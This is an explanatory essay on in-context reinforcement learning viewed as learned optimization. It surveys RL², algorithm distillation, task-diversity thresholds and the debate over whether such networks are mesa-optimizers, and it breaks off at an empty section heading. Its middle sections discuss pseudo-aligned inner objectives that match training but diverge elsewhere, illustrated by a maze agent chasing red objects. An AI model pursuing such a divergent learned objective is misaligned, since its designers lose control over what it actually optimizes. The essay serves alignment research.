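# In-Context Reinforcement Learning as a Case of Learned Optimization

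## Reinforcement learning, learning in context, and optimizers inside trained models

In-context reinforcement learning occurs when a trained model improves at a task by using rewards recorded in its input or memory, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. A network with this ability can do badly on its first attempt at an unfamiliar game and well on its fifth without being retrained. The usual explanation is that the network's ordinary computation from input to output has come to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents this as a hypothesis.

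If that is right, training has produced a learning procedure that no programmer wrote. This is relevant to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Since 2019, alignment researchers have discussed the possibility that training produces a model that itself runs an optimization process, with an objective nobody chose. They call this learned optimization. Much of that discussion concerns future systems, but in-context reinforcement learning already exists, in some cases in networks with only 48 memory units.

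### Policies, rewards and weights

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a numerical signal. A system, the agent, receives an observation of its surroundings and chooses an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. One attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end, is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

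G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that takes the data gathered so far and outputs a policy. This definition does not require a person to have written the function.

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network. Its weights determine how it turns any input into an output, and training changes them gradually over many examples. Its activations are the intermediate values it computes from a particular input, so they vary even when the weights are fixed. A recurrent network passes some of its activations, called the hidden state, from each step to the next as a memory. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead processes a stretch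 of earlier inputs, called its context, each time it produces an output. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores what the agent has learned in the weights, while in-context reinforcement learning stores what it learns about the current task in the hidden state or the context.

### Two nested loops

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a model by reinforcement learning on many tasks so that it learns how to learn new ones. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook. Every kitchen has a different layout, and a robot that learned each kitchen from scratch would be slow and possibly dangerous. The designers therefore train it on many kitchens so that it learns how to get to know a new one.

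In-context reinforcement learning involves two learning processes, one inside the other. The outer loop is training, which changes the model's weights across many tasks, and the inner loop is the learning procedure that the trained model runs within one task. In some forms of meta-reinforcement learning, the inner loop also changes weights, but in the in-context form it works only through memory.

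Besides the episode, the nested loops need a second unit of time, the trial, which is the series of episodes on one task over which the model keeps its memory. For the robot cook, an episode might be one meal and a trial its whole stay in one kitchen. When the trial ends, the memory resets and the outer loop draws a new task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) uses the words this way. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) almost reverses them, using "trial" for a single choice and "episode" for the whole run on one task.

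With θ for the weights and n episodes to a trial, the outer loop looks for the weights that maximize

J(θ) = E[G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ],

where the average runs over tasks drawn from the training distribution. The sum covers the trial rather than the single episode, so an unprofitable first meal costs nothing overall if the robot finds the pots during it and cooks better afterwards. Some designers leave the first few episodes out of the sum altogether, to give the agent a period of free exploration.

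In Wang and colleagues' setup, the network receives each reward as part of its input at the next step (the observed reward), and the algorithm that adjusts the weights receives a copy (the training reward). The two are equal during training. At test time the experimenters set the learning rate to zero, so only the observed reward remains.

### A two-armed bandit

The simplest task that shows all this is the bandit, named after the slot machine. It has two arms, left and right. One pays a coin with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. A fair toss at the start of each trial decides which arm pays more often, and the network's input does not include the result. Each pull is a complete one-step episode, and a trial consists of 100 pulls on the same pair of arms. Wang and colleagues trained and tested networks on this task, which they called "easy", and on versions with probabilities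 of 0.75 and 0.25, and 0.6 and 0.4.

A trial might begin like this:

| Before pull | Record of pulls and payoffs | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | θ |
| 2 | left 0 | θ |
| 3 | left 0, right 1 | θ |
| 4 | left 0, right 1, right 1 | θ |
| 5 | left 0, right 1, right 1, right 0 | θ |

The right-hand column never changes. The network computes the same function before every pull, but the function's input includes the record, which gets longer each time. Its probabilities for left and right can therefore shift during the trial. Erasing the memory returns them to exactly what they were before the first pull.

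A player who knew the better arm would collect 90 coins on average from 100 pulls. Any rule that ignores the payoffs would average 50, because the toss makes each arm equally likely to be the good one. Any gain above 50 has to come from the record of payoffs. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input and left the other inputs in place, and performance dropped to chance.

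### Three routes to learning in context

The oldest approach to in-context reinforcement learning is RL², short for reinforcement learning of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Duan and colleagues and Wang and colleagues published it in the same month of 2016. Both teams trained a recurrent network on live interaction with many tasks. At each step, Duan and colleagues' network receives the current state, its last action, the resulting reward and a flag that marks the end of an episode. Its hidden state carries over between episodes of the same trial and resets between trials. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward of each trial. At test time, the network starts a new task with a reset hidden state and fixed weights, so it can learn about the task only from the results of its own actions. On five-armed bandits with 100 pulls and randomly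 drawn payoff rates, the network collected 78.7 coins on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method designed for bandits.

The network did less well on the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, where it earned a total reward of 438.9, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins index's choices, and it performed as well as the index. The architecture could therefore represent a better procedure than the one outer-loop training had produced.

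Researchers have since applied the RL² method to language models. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, 2025) trained on trials of up to three episodes and had the model write a reflection on each failed attempt before the next one. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, 2026) also used three episodes, but simply kept the full history in the context. They trained on five games, including Wordle and Minesweeper, and tested on two others, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. On those two, their 14-billion-parameter model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

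The second route is imitation, and Duan and colleagues' copy of the Gittins method was an early, small instance. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) generalized it in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, and Moeini and colleagues credit them with coining the term "in-context reinforcement learning". Laskin, Wang and colleagues first ran ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms on thousands of separate tasks and saved the full history of each run, from early mistakes to competent behavior. Then they trained a transformer to predict every action in these histories from what came before it. The outer loop only improves these predictions and never maximizes reward, though rewards are part of the data. Because the recorded agents improve over time, a network that predicts their actions well has to output a somewhat better policy than the one shown in its context. At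 test time, the context starts empty and the network fills it with its own attempts.

Two of Laskin and colleagues' comparisons show that the learning histories matter. In the first, a network trained only on the play of experts that had finished learning mostly failed to improve in context. The second used a ten-armed bandit in which the odd-numbered arms were more likely to give a reward during training, and the even-numbered arms at test. A network that had only memorized the good arms would have done terribly. The network trained on learning histories did nearly as well as the bandit algorithm that produced them, while their RL² network handled the training odds but did not adapt to the reversed ones.

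The third route needs no special training. A user puts a language model's past attempts and their scores into its prompt. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) presented the bandit problem this way, as a story about a gambler who visits different casinos. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to harder tasks. In each round, the model receives the task, all its earlier answers with a number labelled "Reward" for each, and an instruction to try something new or to build on the best answer so far. One task was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24. After 50 rounds, GPT-4.1 had solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once, compared with 49 per cent when it answered each time without seeing its earlier answers and rewards. The rewards were GPT-4.1's own estimates of how promising each step looked.

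The rewards may contribute little to this improvement. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) kept the past attempts in the prompt but changed the scores. When they inverted the scores, so that the worst attempts had the highest scores, the model still improved well beyond the level it reached without any record of past attempts. Using random scores or removing them made hardly any difference. They also tested six models on coding problems with a fixed set of past attempts, which gave 360 pairs of model and problem. The true scores beat both the random and the inverted ones in 14 pairs. In 133 pairs the record helped but the true scores did not beat both alternatives, and in the remaining 213 the record did not help.

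Song and colleagues did report worse results without rewards, but their reward-free conditions either told the model only to answer differently each time or marked every answer with a zero, and neither change simply removes the reward signal. Better evidence for their view comes from a test in which the model had to write the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Its scores kept rising over 200 rounds, while repeated sampling levelled off early. Still, of the three routes, prompting has the weakest claim to be called in-context reinforcement learning, because Wang and colleagues' network fell to chance without the observed reward, while Kwon and colleagues' models kept improving much as before.

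### Optimizers that training produces

The alignment vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). In that paper, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching.

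Training a network is a search through possible weights, so the training algorithm is an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and they call its criterion for selecting weights the base objective. The trained network is usually not an optimizer itself. If it is, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word they translate as "below", and they call the criterion used in its own search the mesa-objective, or inner objective. They stress that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a smaller agent inside it. They compare this to evolution, which selected organisms for spreading their genes but produced human brains that plan for other goals, sometimes including a life without children.

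A system's behavioural objective is the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour alone, given perfect inference. Everything has a behavioural objective in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap can be said to have the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. A mesa-optimizer's behavioural objective should be informative, because its inner objective steers its behaviour.

Programmers write down the base objective, but training selects the inner one, keeping whatever inner objective happened to produce good scores. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the two to match. Outer alignment is the separate problem of choosing a base objective that captures what the programmers want. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if its inner objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it elsewhere, and robustly aligned if the two also agree in new conditions.

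Hubinger and colleagues illustrate pseudo-alignment with a maze. During training, the agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" therefore earn the same reward in every training maze. If the agent is then placed in mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red, it may go to the blue door, which would be robust alignment, or it may go just as skilfully to a red object that is not a door. In the second case, its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but its objective has not. The maze is a thought experiment, and they do not report running it.

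These terms apply fairly easily to the slot-machine example. For an RL² network, the outer loop is the base optimizer, and the base objective is the expected number of coins per trial. For Laskin and colleagues' transformer, the base objective is to predict recorded actions accurately, even though the resulting behaviour collects reward. Whether the trained network counts as an optimizer is disputed, and if it does, the same pulls would be consistent with several inner objectives.

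Hubinger and colleagues themselves connected mesa-optimization to this research. They distinguished it from meta-optimization, in which the assigned task is to produce a good optimizer. Mesa-optimization happens when the search for a solution to some other task finds an optimizer because one is useful there. Meta-learning can work either way, and they cited the 2016 papers by Wang and colleagues and by Duan and colleagues as examples that try to exploit mesa-optimization. They cautiously judged that this kind of meta-learning seemed closer to producing mesa-optimizers than any other machine learning research that existed in 2019. They attributed the claim that the networks had learned to run a learning procedure to the two teams.

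## When training produces a model that learns from reward by itself

Duan and colleagues designed their training to produce a network that learns. The more important case for alignment is when ordinary training produces an inner learner that nobody asked for. A 2018 neuroscience paper set out the few premises behind the argument that this should happen often.

### Three conditions and four ingredients

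In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018) proposed that the brain's dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex to run a learning algorithm of its own. They argued that three conditions are together sufficient for one learning algorithm to give rise to a second: the system is a recurrent network whose inputs include its recent actions and rewards, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights, and the environment poses a series of related tasks.

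If the tasks differ, no fixed sequence of actions does well on all of them. The network is not given the identity of the task, but its past actions and rewards contain evidence about it, and its memory carries that evidence forward. Because the outer loop strengthens whatever earns more reward across the series, it tends to favour weights that use the evidence to make better choices. Such weights implement a learning procedure, whether or not anyone intended one.

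Their simulations fit this account. As in the 2016 experiments, the network learned new bandits with its weights fixed. When the two payoff probabilities always summed to 1 during training, so that a poor result on one arm was evidence that the other was better, the network found the better arm faster. In another simulation, the payoffs alternated between stable and volatile periods, and the network's learning rate (how far a single result shifted its later choices) rose in the volatile periods. This rate was also orders of magnitude higher than the outer loop's learning rate of 0.00005, so the inner procedure differed from the one that produced it.

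The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* that none of this should surprise anyone. If anything, his objection strengthens the case that inner learners are common.

*Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, states its claim in the title and lists four conditions for learned optimization. The agent needs observations that correlate with reward, so that it can learn to recognize when it is getting closer to something valuable. It needs observations that correlate with its own past actions, so that it can tell which of them helped. It needs a memory that persists over time, so that it can refine its understanding of the current task. And it needs to be trained on a distribution of tasks, because a memorized sequence of actions would be enough for a single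 unchanging task.

The 2018 network's inputs already included the first two ingredients. The post adds the argument that all four are the default in reinforcement learning. Most games and robotics environments show the agent what its actions do and which states give reward, though bandits are an exception. Designers of capable agents will usually include memory because most real tasks hide part of their state, and an agent without internal memory can sometimes store information in its surroundings. Most single tasks are also, in effect, narrow distributions of tasks. A maze with a random starting point is one example, and even a maze with a fixed start becomes a distribution if the agent chooses its actions partly at random. Conjecture concludes that inner reinforcement learning is "pretty much inevitable in most interesting settings".

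The step about single tasks is the weakest. An agent placed at a random point in a familiar maze has to respond to its location, but if it can see that location, it has nothing to learn from its rewards. The post describes the point as somewhat pedantic and accepts that it blurs the line between inner reinforcement learning and merely adapting during a task. To get in-context reinforcement learning, Laskin and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that an agent cannot easily identify from its observations. In their "dark room", the agent sees its own coordinates but not the goal, and it learns that it has reached the goal only when it receives a reward. The tasks must therefore differ in some way that affects reward and that the agent can discover only by acting.

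The second of the three 2018 conditions turned out to be unnecessary. Laskin and colleagues' transformer learned in context even though its outer loop used only imitation.

### Where the optimization gets done

Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by thinking about costs. Doing well in an environment takes a certain amount of optimization, and either the training process or the trained model has to supply it. They measured optimization in bits, one for each time a process halves the set of candidate policies. Picking one policy out of eight takes three bits. Their toy model then asks how much of the work training should delegate:

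x* = argmaxₓ [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

- N is the number of different instances in the environment, each of which requires a completely distinct policy.
- P is the total optimization, in bits, that the outer loop can apply. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- x is the optimization that the trained model performs by itself in each instance it meets.
- f(x) is what the outer loop has to spend to obtain a model capable of x bits.
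- x* is the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

The expression adds up the optimization that one instance receives. The outer loop uses f(x) bits to produce the inner optimizer and spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits over all N instances. The second term is not divided by N because the inner optimizer works only on the current instance.

Suppose f(x) = x² and P = 400. The derivative of the expression is 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x* = N/2.

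| N | x* | Cost of the inner optimizer | Bits per instance without it | Bits per instance with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200.5 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 25 |
| 40 | 20 | 400 | 10 | 20 |

With two instances, the inner optimizer raises the total optimization per instance by only 0.25%. With twenty, the outer loop uses 100 of its 400 bits to build the inner optimizer, which leaves 15 bits per instance. The inner optimizer adds 10 more to each, for a total of 25 instead of the 20 each would get without it. With forty, all 400 bits go into the inner optimizer, which then contributes 20 bits per instance. Its contribution stays at 20 for any larger number of instances, because training has no more bits to put into it.

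Hubinger and colleagues say that the model makes many questionable simplifications, and the result depends on several of them. If the instances share a common solution, the outer loop can work it out once and does not need to divide its effort by N. The model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N, on the grounds that a general optimization procedure looks much the same wherever it runs. The result also depends on the shape of f. If a fixed 100 bits were needed on top of x², for the parts that must be in place before any inner optimization works, the gain at N = 20 would vanish, and with fewer instances training would do better without an inner optimizer.

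Real training may also fail to find the best x. It changes the weights in small steps, each of which usually has to improve performance, and a half-built optimizer may perform no better than no optimizer at all. Hubinger and colleagues call this the problem of reachability. The model is also limited because x covers any optimization done at run time, including planning ahead in chess. It therefore gives a reason to expect inner optimizers in general, but not learning from reward in particular.

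In an online discussion, Hubinger later gave a reason that applies more directly to learning. The outer loop can change the weights only after the model has acted, so if acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself. Another participant replied that a reinforcement learning algorithm can update the weights after every step, and expected that a recurrent network trained this way on many bandits would still learn to learn. Hubinger answered that even then the update comes after the action. The participant agreed, but pointed out that this argument applies only to learning within a single step. If the network stores something in memory for its next step, the outer loop could in principle have written it into the weights by then.

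The critic instead preferred the explanation that weight updates are a poor way to keep track of a task. To play a bandit well, a player needs little more than a tally of pulls and payoffs for each arm. A recurrent network can keep that tally in its activations and revise it as sharply as the evidence requires, but training changes the weights in small local steps that may not lead from one tally to the next. The gap between the inner and outer learning rates in the 2018 simulations fits this explanation well. On this view, inner learners appear because they are faster than the outer loop and better suited to the task, and the order of acting and updating matters less.

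### How many tasks it takes

The toy model predicts that more varied training favours inner optimizers, but it doesn't give a realistic estimate of how many tasks are needed. The most careful measurement of that number comes from a simpler problem without rewards. Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task is a hidden list w of eight numbers. The network reads a sequence of 16 examples, each with a random input x and a target y = w·x plus noise, and predicts each target from the examples before it. Before training, they drew M lists at random, and every training sequence used one of them.

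Two known formulas mark the ends of the range. A memorizing predictor treats the M training lists as the only possibilities. It averages them, giving list wᵢ a weight proportional to

exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² ),

where σ² is the variance of the noise and the sum runs over the examples so far. Lists that fit the examples count for more. No method does better on the training tasks, but this one does poorly on new tasks. The other formula, ridge regression, stores no lists and estimates w directly from the examples:

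ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X and y contain the inputs and targets seen so far, and I is the identity matrix. This method is best when each task is a fresh random draw.

An eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues located the turning point by training the network on more sequences from the same tasks. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, the extra data pushed the network towards memorizing, while above it the network moved towards ridge regression and solved new tasks about as well as possible.

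Above the threshold, the memorizing predictor would still have scored better on the training criterion than the network did, so this last result does not fit a simple account in which the outer loop selects whatever scores best. Raventós and colleagues suspect that training is biased away from solutions like the memorizing predictor. Consistent with this, an explicit penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, though it also made performance worse.

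A four-layer network crossed over between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making it deeper or wider raised this threshold, although widening the eight-layer network had no effect. Hubinger and colleagues had expected more capacity to make inner optimizers more likely, since a larger model can represent more algorithms. But a larger model can also memorize more tasks. The threshold rose fairly slowly with the difficulty of the problem, from about 2¹⁴ tasks with eight numbers per list to about 2¹⁶ with 32.

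*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later confirmed the shift from memorizing to generalizing, finding it consistently across several settings, including one based on balls and urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) shows that the spread of the training tasks matters as well as their number. In its experiments, the training tasks came from a cap on a sphere of possible tasks, and the test tasks came from the opposite side. Networks did well on the test tasks only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, more than halfway to the opposite point, and this angle hardly changed with the dimension of the problem. A model trained on thousands of near-identical tasks may therefore still fail on tasks that differ from them.

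*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a more optimistic account, describing diversity through low-dimensional subspaces, roughly the separate directions in which tasks can vary. Diversity sped up training because networks first learned what the tasks had in common and then picked up the differences much faster. The networks could also solve tasks of a kind that had no chance of occurring in training. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports a possible drawback. Raising the number of tasks from 24 to 192, while keeping the total amount of training data the same, narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new tasks. A learner that builds its own features from the data narrowed the gap mainly by doing better on new tasks, but a kernel learner, which relies on fixed features, did so partly by doing worse on familiar ones.

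The main complication is that in-context learning can be temporary. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a limited number of Markov chains, which set the probability of the next symbol based on the current one. When the number of chains was below one threshold, the network memorized them. The study also found evidence of a second, higher threshold, above which the network kept a general method indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, the network learned the general method first, then replaced it with memorization as training continued. Raventós and colleagues similarly found that networks below their threshold approached ridge regression early in training and then moved away from it. A test for in-context learning can therefore give different results at different points in the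 same training run.

### Tasks with rewards

Regression networks are given the right answers and don't have to explore, so their thresholds may not apply to reinforcement learning. No experiment has measured the effect of task diversity in reinforcement learning in comparable detail, but two large experiments give some idea of it.

Laskin and colleagues used a grid room in which the agent must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The key and the door can each be in 81 positions, which gives 6,561 tasks. The training data covered fewer than 2,000 of them, yet the transformer came close to the best possible score on a test set made up mostly of unseen tasks. That number is small compared with the regression threshold, but the transformer was trained on records of other agents learning, so the data already contained the behaviour it had to learn.

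DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team applied RL² to a simulated three-dimensional world in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The tasks depend on rules such as "when the yellow sphere is near the black cube, both disappear and a new object appears". The designers can hide some of these rules, so the agent has to find them by experiment. The agent, called AdA, uses a transformer as its memory. During training, each trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds each.

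The team tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator, with its weights fixed. On more than 80 per cent of the tasks, its score in the last episode rose as it had more episodes to practise. It kept improving in trials of up to 13 episodes, about twice the longest it had trained on. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA and human players improved at similar rates. Humans solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in AdA's training world, so its ability to learn seems to have depended on what its training covered.

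The team tested the effect of task diversity by training some agents on a pool of 200 million tasks and others on a pool of 25 billion. Agents of the same size did better with the larger pool, and the difference was greater for the larger network. The team concluded that large models are especially prone to overfitting a small pool, which agrees with the effect of capacity on the regression threshold. But even the smaller pool was enormous, so the comparison cannot show how small a pool would have to be for agents to mainly memorize tasks.

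AdA is also evidence against the idea that training produces inner learners of this quality by default. When the team picked training tasks at random from the pool, the agent adapted much less well than when an automatic curriculum selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for it. The team also began training by having the agent imitate a smaller, previously trained one. All these versions had the ingredients on Conjecture's list, but the agents varied a great deal in how well they learned.

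Language models need far fewer new tasks. Lin and colleagues used only 512 instances of each training game, but their model had already learned from a huge body of text, so their result is little evidence of how many instances a network trained from scratch would need.

### What would break the argument

Narrow training is the most obvious way to prevent a model from learning from reward by itself. Hubinger and colleagues suggested, as a safety measure, that developers could build many restricted systems, each for its own kind of task, instead of one general system. The regression results support the idea to some extent, since networks trained on few tasks did not learn new ones. However, this also made those networks useless on anything unfamiliar.

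Even when situations vary, a simple rule can make an inner learner unnecessary. Simple rules play tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example, so training doesn't favour a model that searches or learns during the game. The same is true whenever the first observation identifies the task, because the network can then look up a stored response. Which solution is favoured also depends on the training method. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on computing time to favour rules worked out in advance, and a penalty on the length of the model's description to favour inner optimizers, because they are compact. Their example is a long maze, where a general method for finding paths can take less space to describe than the list of turns.

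The argument also fails if the model has no memory, and having some memory is not always enough. Laskin and colleagues varied the length of their transformer's context. The first signs of learning appeared when the context covered about one episode, and near-optimal learning required two to four. In the Adaptive Agents Team's experiments, a plain recurrent network failed to adapt, although it could in principle carry information forward indefinitely. Giving it access to 64 stored past activations recovered most of the performance of the team's transformer.

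Experimenters can easily check these conditions in a grid room, where they choose the tasks and can count them. Checking them for a language model is much harder because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity. A developer who wanted to keep such a model below the threshold would therefore not know what to count.

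## Does learning from reward in context count as optimization?

Researchers agree that a trained network can get better at an unfamiliar bandit while its weights stay fixed, but they disagree about whether such a network is an optimizer. They disagree partly about what "optimizer" means and partly about what the network computes between reading a payoff and choosing an arm, which often can't be determined from its score.

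### Strict and loose definitions

Under Hubinger and colleagues' strict definition, an optimizer must search internally and score what it finds by an objective it represents. A planning program qualifies, but a bottle cap does not, and a network that labels images usually does not either. Their example of a network that qualifies is TreeQN, a reinforcement learning agent that searches a tree of possible futures before acting, but its designers built the search into it.

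Hubinger and colleagues focused on search because a system that looks for whatever scores best on a goal may find extreme ways of reaching it. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for the behaviour they worry about. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the part of their work about when inner optimizers arise, adds that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to judge whether a particular network is one. One critic noted that humans would probably not count as optimizers under their definition, since the brain presumably has no part that spells out an objective function for the rest to maximize. This is awkward because humans are their main example of optimizers produced by evolution.

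The AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses "optimization" more widely, and in *Selection vs Control* he distinguishes two kinds. Selection means looking through many possibilities and picking one. Control, as in a thermostat or a guided missile, means continually pushing the world towards some state, without being able to take back a move and try another. A controller need not represent its objective anywhere. An observer has to infer one, and Demski thinks there may be no single correct answer.

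In 2020 he applied the distinction to optimizers inside trained models and called the two cases mesa-search and mesa-control. He found mesa-search more worrying because a searching system could model the world, including its own training process, and plan around it, which a thermostat-like collection of simple rules could not do. But he did not think this made mesa-control safe. A reinforcement learning algorithm running inside a network might do no search and still adapt to new situations in ways its designers did not foresee.

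On the loosest view, any learning at run time counts as optimization. A participant in a later forum discussion argued that every large language model since GPT-3 has been a mesa-optimizer because they all learn from examples in their prompts. Demski had already noted a difficulty with this view, which is that there is no obvious point at which a good model becomes a general learning algorithm. A system that predicts the weather in a place where rain tends to last will expect more rain after one rainy day, and its forecasts will improve during the rainy spell, but it has only a good model of the local weather. If the patterns become more varied and keep shifting, a good enough model starts to resemble a general learning algorithm. Demski wanted to reserve the term "mesa-learner" for systems with a general-purpose learning procedure. He said he had no idea whether the reinforcement learning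 networks had one.

### Three ways to play the slot machine

The bandit with payoff probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 is simple enough that we can test these definitions on mechanisms we fully understand. Each pull gives the player one clue about which arm is better. A coin from the left arm or an empty pull on the right suggests that left is better, and the opposite results suggest that right is better. The clue is correct with probability 0.9 whichever arm the player pulls.

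Consider three players, each of which picks its first arm at random:

- The *stay-or-switch rule* repeats its last choice after a win and changes arms after a loss. It therefore always follows the latest clue, and needs to remember only which arm to pull next.
- The *counter* stores a number d, the clues for left minus the clues for right. It pulls left if d is positive and right if d is negative. If d is zero, it follows the latest clue.
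- The *planner* works out the probability b that left is the better arm. It then imagines every possible run of pulls and payoffs to the end of the trial and chooses the arm with the higher expected total of coins.

The rule and the counter act identically through pull 3. With one clue, both follow it. With two clues, either the clues agree or they cancel out, and in both cases the counter also ends up following the latest one. The two can first differ at pull 4, when the latest clue may contradict both of the earlier ones. The counter then picks the better arm whenever at least two of its three clues are correct, which has probability

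0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The rule picks the better arm 90 per cent of the time at every pull from pull 4 onward. In the trial shown earlier, the record before pull 5 was left 0, right 1, right 1, right 0. The first three clues favour right and the last favours left, so the rule switches to left while the counter stays with right. Over 100 pulls the rule averages about 81.7 coins and the counter about 89.4, close to the 90 that a player who knew the better arm would average.

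The planner does no better than the counter. For its next pull it compares

left: 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) + V

right: 0.1b + 0.9(1 − b) + V

where V is the expected number of coins from all the pulls after that one. V is the same in both lines because the two arms are equally informative. The next clue points to left with probability 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) whichever arm the planner pulls, so the choice has no effect on what it will know later. V cancels, and the planner pulls left when b is above one half, which is exactly when d is positive. If they treat ties alike, the planner and the counter make the same choice after every possible record.

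| Mechanism | Coins per 100 pulls | Searches using an explicit objective | Steers towards coins | Improves during the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay-or-switch rule | 81.7 | no | yes | only after the first pull |
| Counter | 89.4 | no | yes | yes |
| Planner | 89.4 | yes | yes | yes |

The strict definition puts the planner and the counter in different categories, although no experiment on this bandit could tell them apart by their behavior. A small change to the program can also change its category. If the counter calculated each arm's expected payoff and chose the larger, instead of checking the sign of d, it would have two candidates and a score for each, and someone could reasonably call the comparison a very short search. The loosest definition is too broad, since it arguably covers even the stay-or-switch rule, which improves exactly once.

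Another participant in these forum discussions suggested a more useful test, based on the view that the arguments about mesa-optimization concern general problem solving, meaning a process that takes in an objective and returns something that scores highly on it. If the aim changed to finishing with exactly 50 coins, the planner would need only a new way to score its imagined futures, but the counter has no part that could take in the new aim.

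Planning and counting lead to different choices when some arms are more informative than others. Wang and colleagues trained a network on such a task in 2016, with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but its reward multiplied by ten was the number of the arm that gave 5. A player who only wanted the best immediate reward would avoid the eleventh arm, which gives 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for any of the others. Searching the first ten arms one by one would earn 11 on average over the five pulls. The trained network instead pulled the eleventh arm first and then the arm it identified, which earns 20.55 on average.

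The network gave up immediate reward to get information for later, which resembles planning but may not have required any at run time. The informative arm was in the same position in every trial, so training could have stored a fixed opening move and a way to interpret the result.

### The debate of 2020

Adam Scholl's forum post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* brought these questions to the attention of alignment researchers. It presented the 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues on the prefrontal cortex as a case of learning algorithms emerging spontaneously. One reader called learning with frozen weights crazy and took it as evidence that mesa-optimization is likely and hard to avoid. Demski at first wrote that it greatly raised his estimate of the odds that the problem would arise in practice, but he later described the evidence as small.

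Rohin Shah objected that the result should surprise nobody, based on two pieces of textbook theory. When an agent cannot see everything that matters about its situation, its best policy has to depend on its history. And reinforcement learning, when it works, finds policies close to the best one. Together these predict the result without any assumption about how the network works internally, so Shah considered the paper to be almost no evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm. He accepted the phrase "learning algorithm" and thought that "learning" and "conditioning on observations" were both reasonable descriptions of what the network did.

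Another commenter had made a similar point about a task in which the network chooses between two images. The policy might pick whichever image had recently earned the most reward and occasionally choose at random. A network following this rule would not go through the possible actions and score each one.

Evan Hubinger, the lead author of the 2019 paper, agreed that the result was neither new nor evidence about the internal structure of models. Scholl found this hard to reconcile with the paper, which had described the same line of research as the closest to producing mesa-optimizers. But the two statements are compatible, because the paper guessed which kind of training is most likely to produce an inner optimizer, while Hubinger's comment was about what an improving score can prove. The example of the three slot-machine players supports his point.

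Scholl's better reply was that the researchers had run an experiment to distinguish a network that looks ahead from one that does not, in addition to looking at improving scores. If the network evaluated its actions by "look-ahead planning" when choosing between them, that sounded to him like search.

### The two-step task

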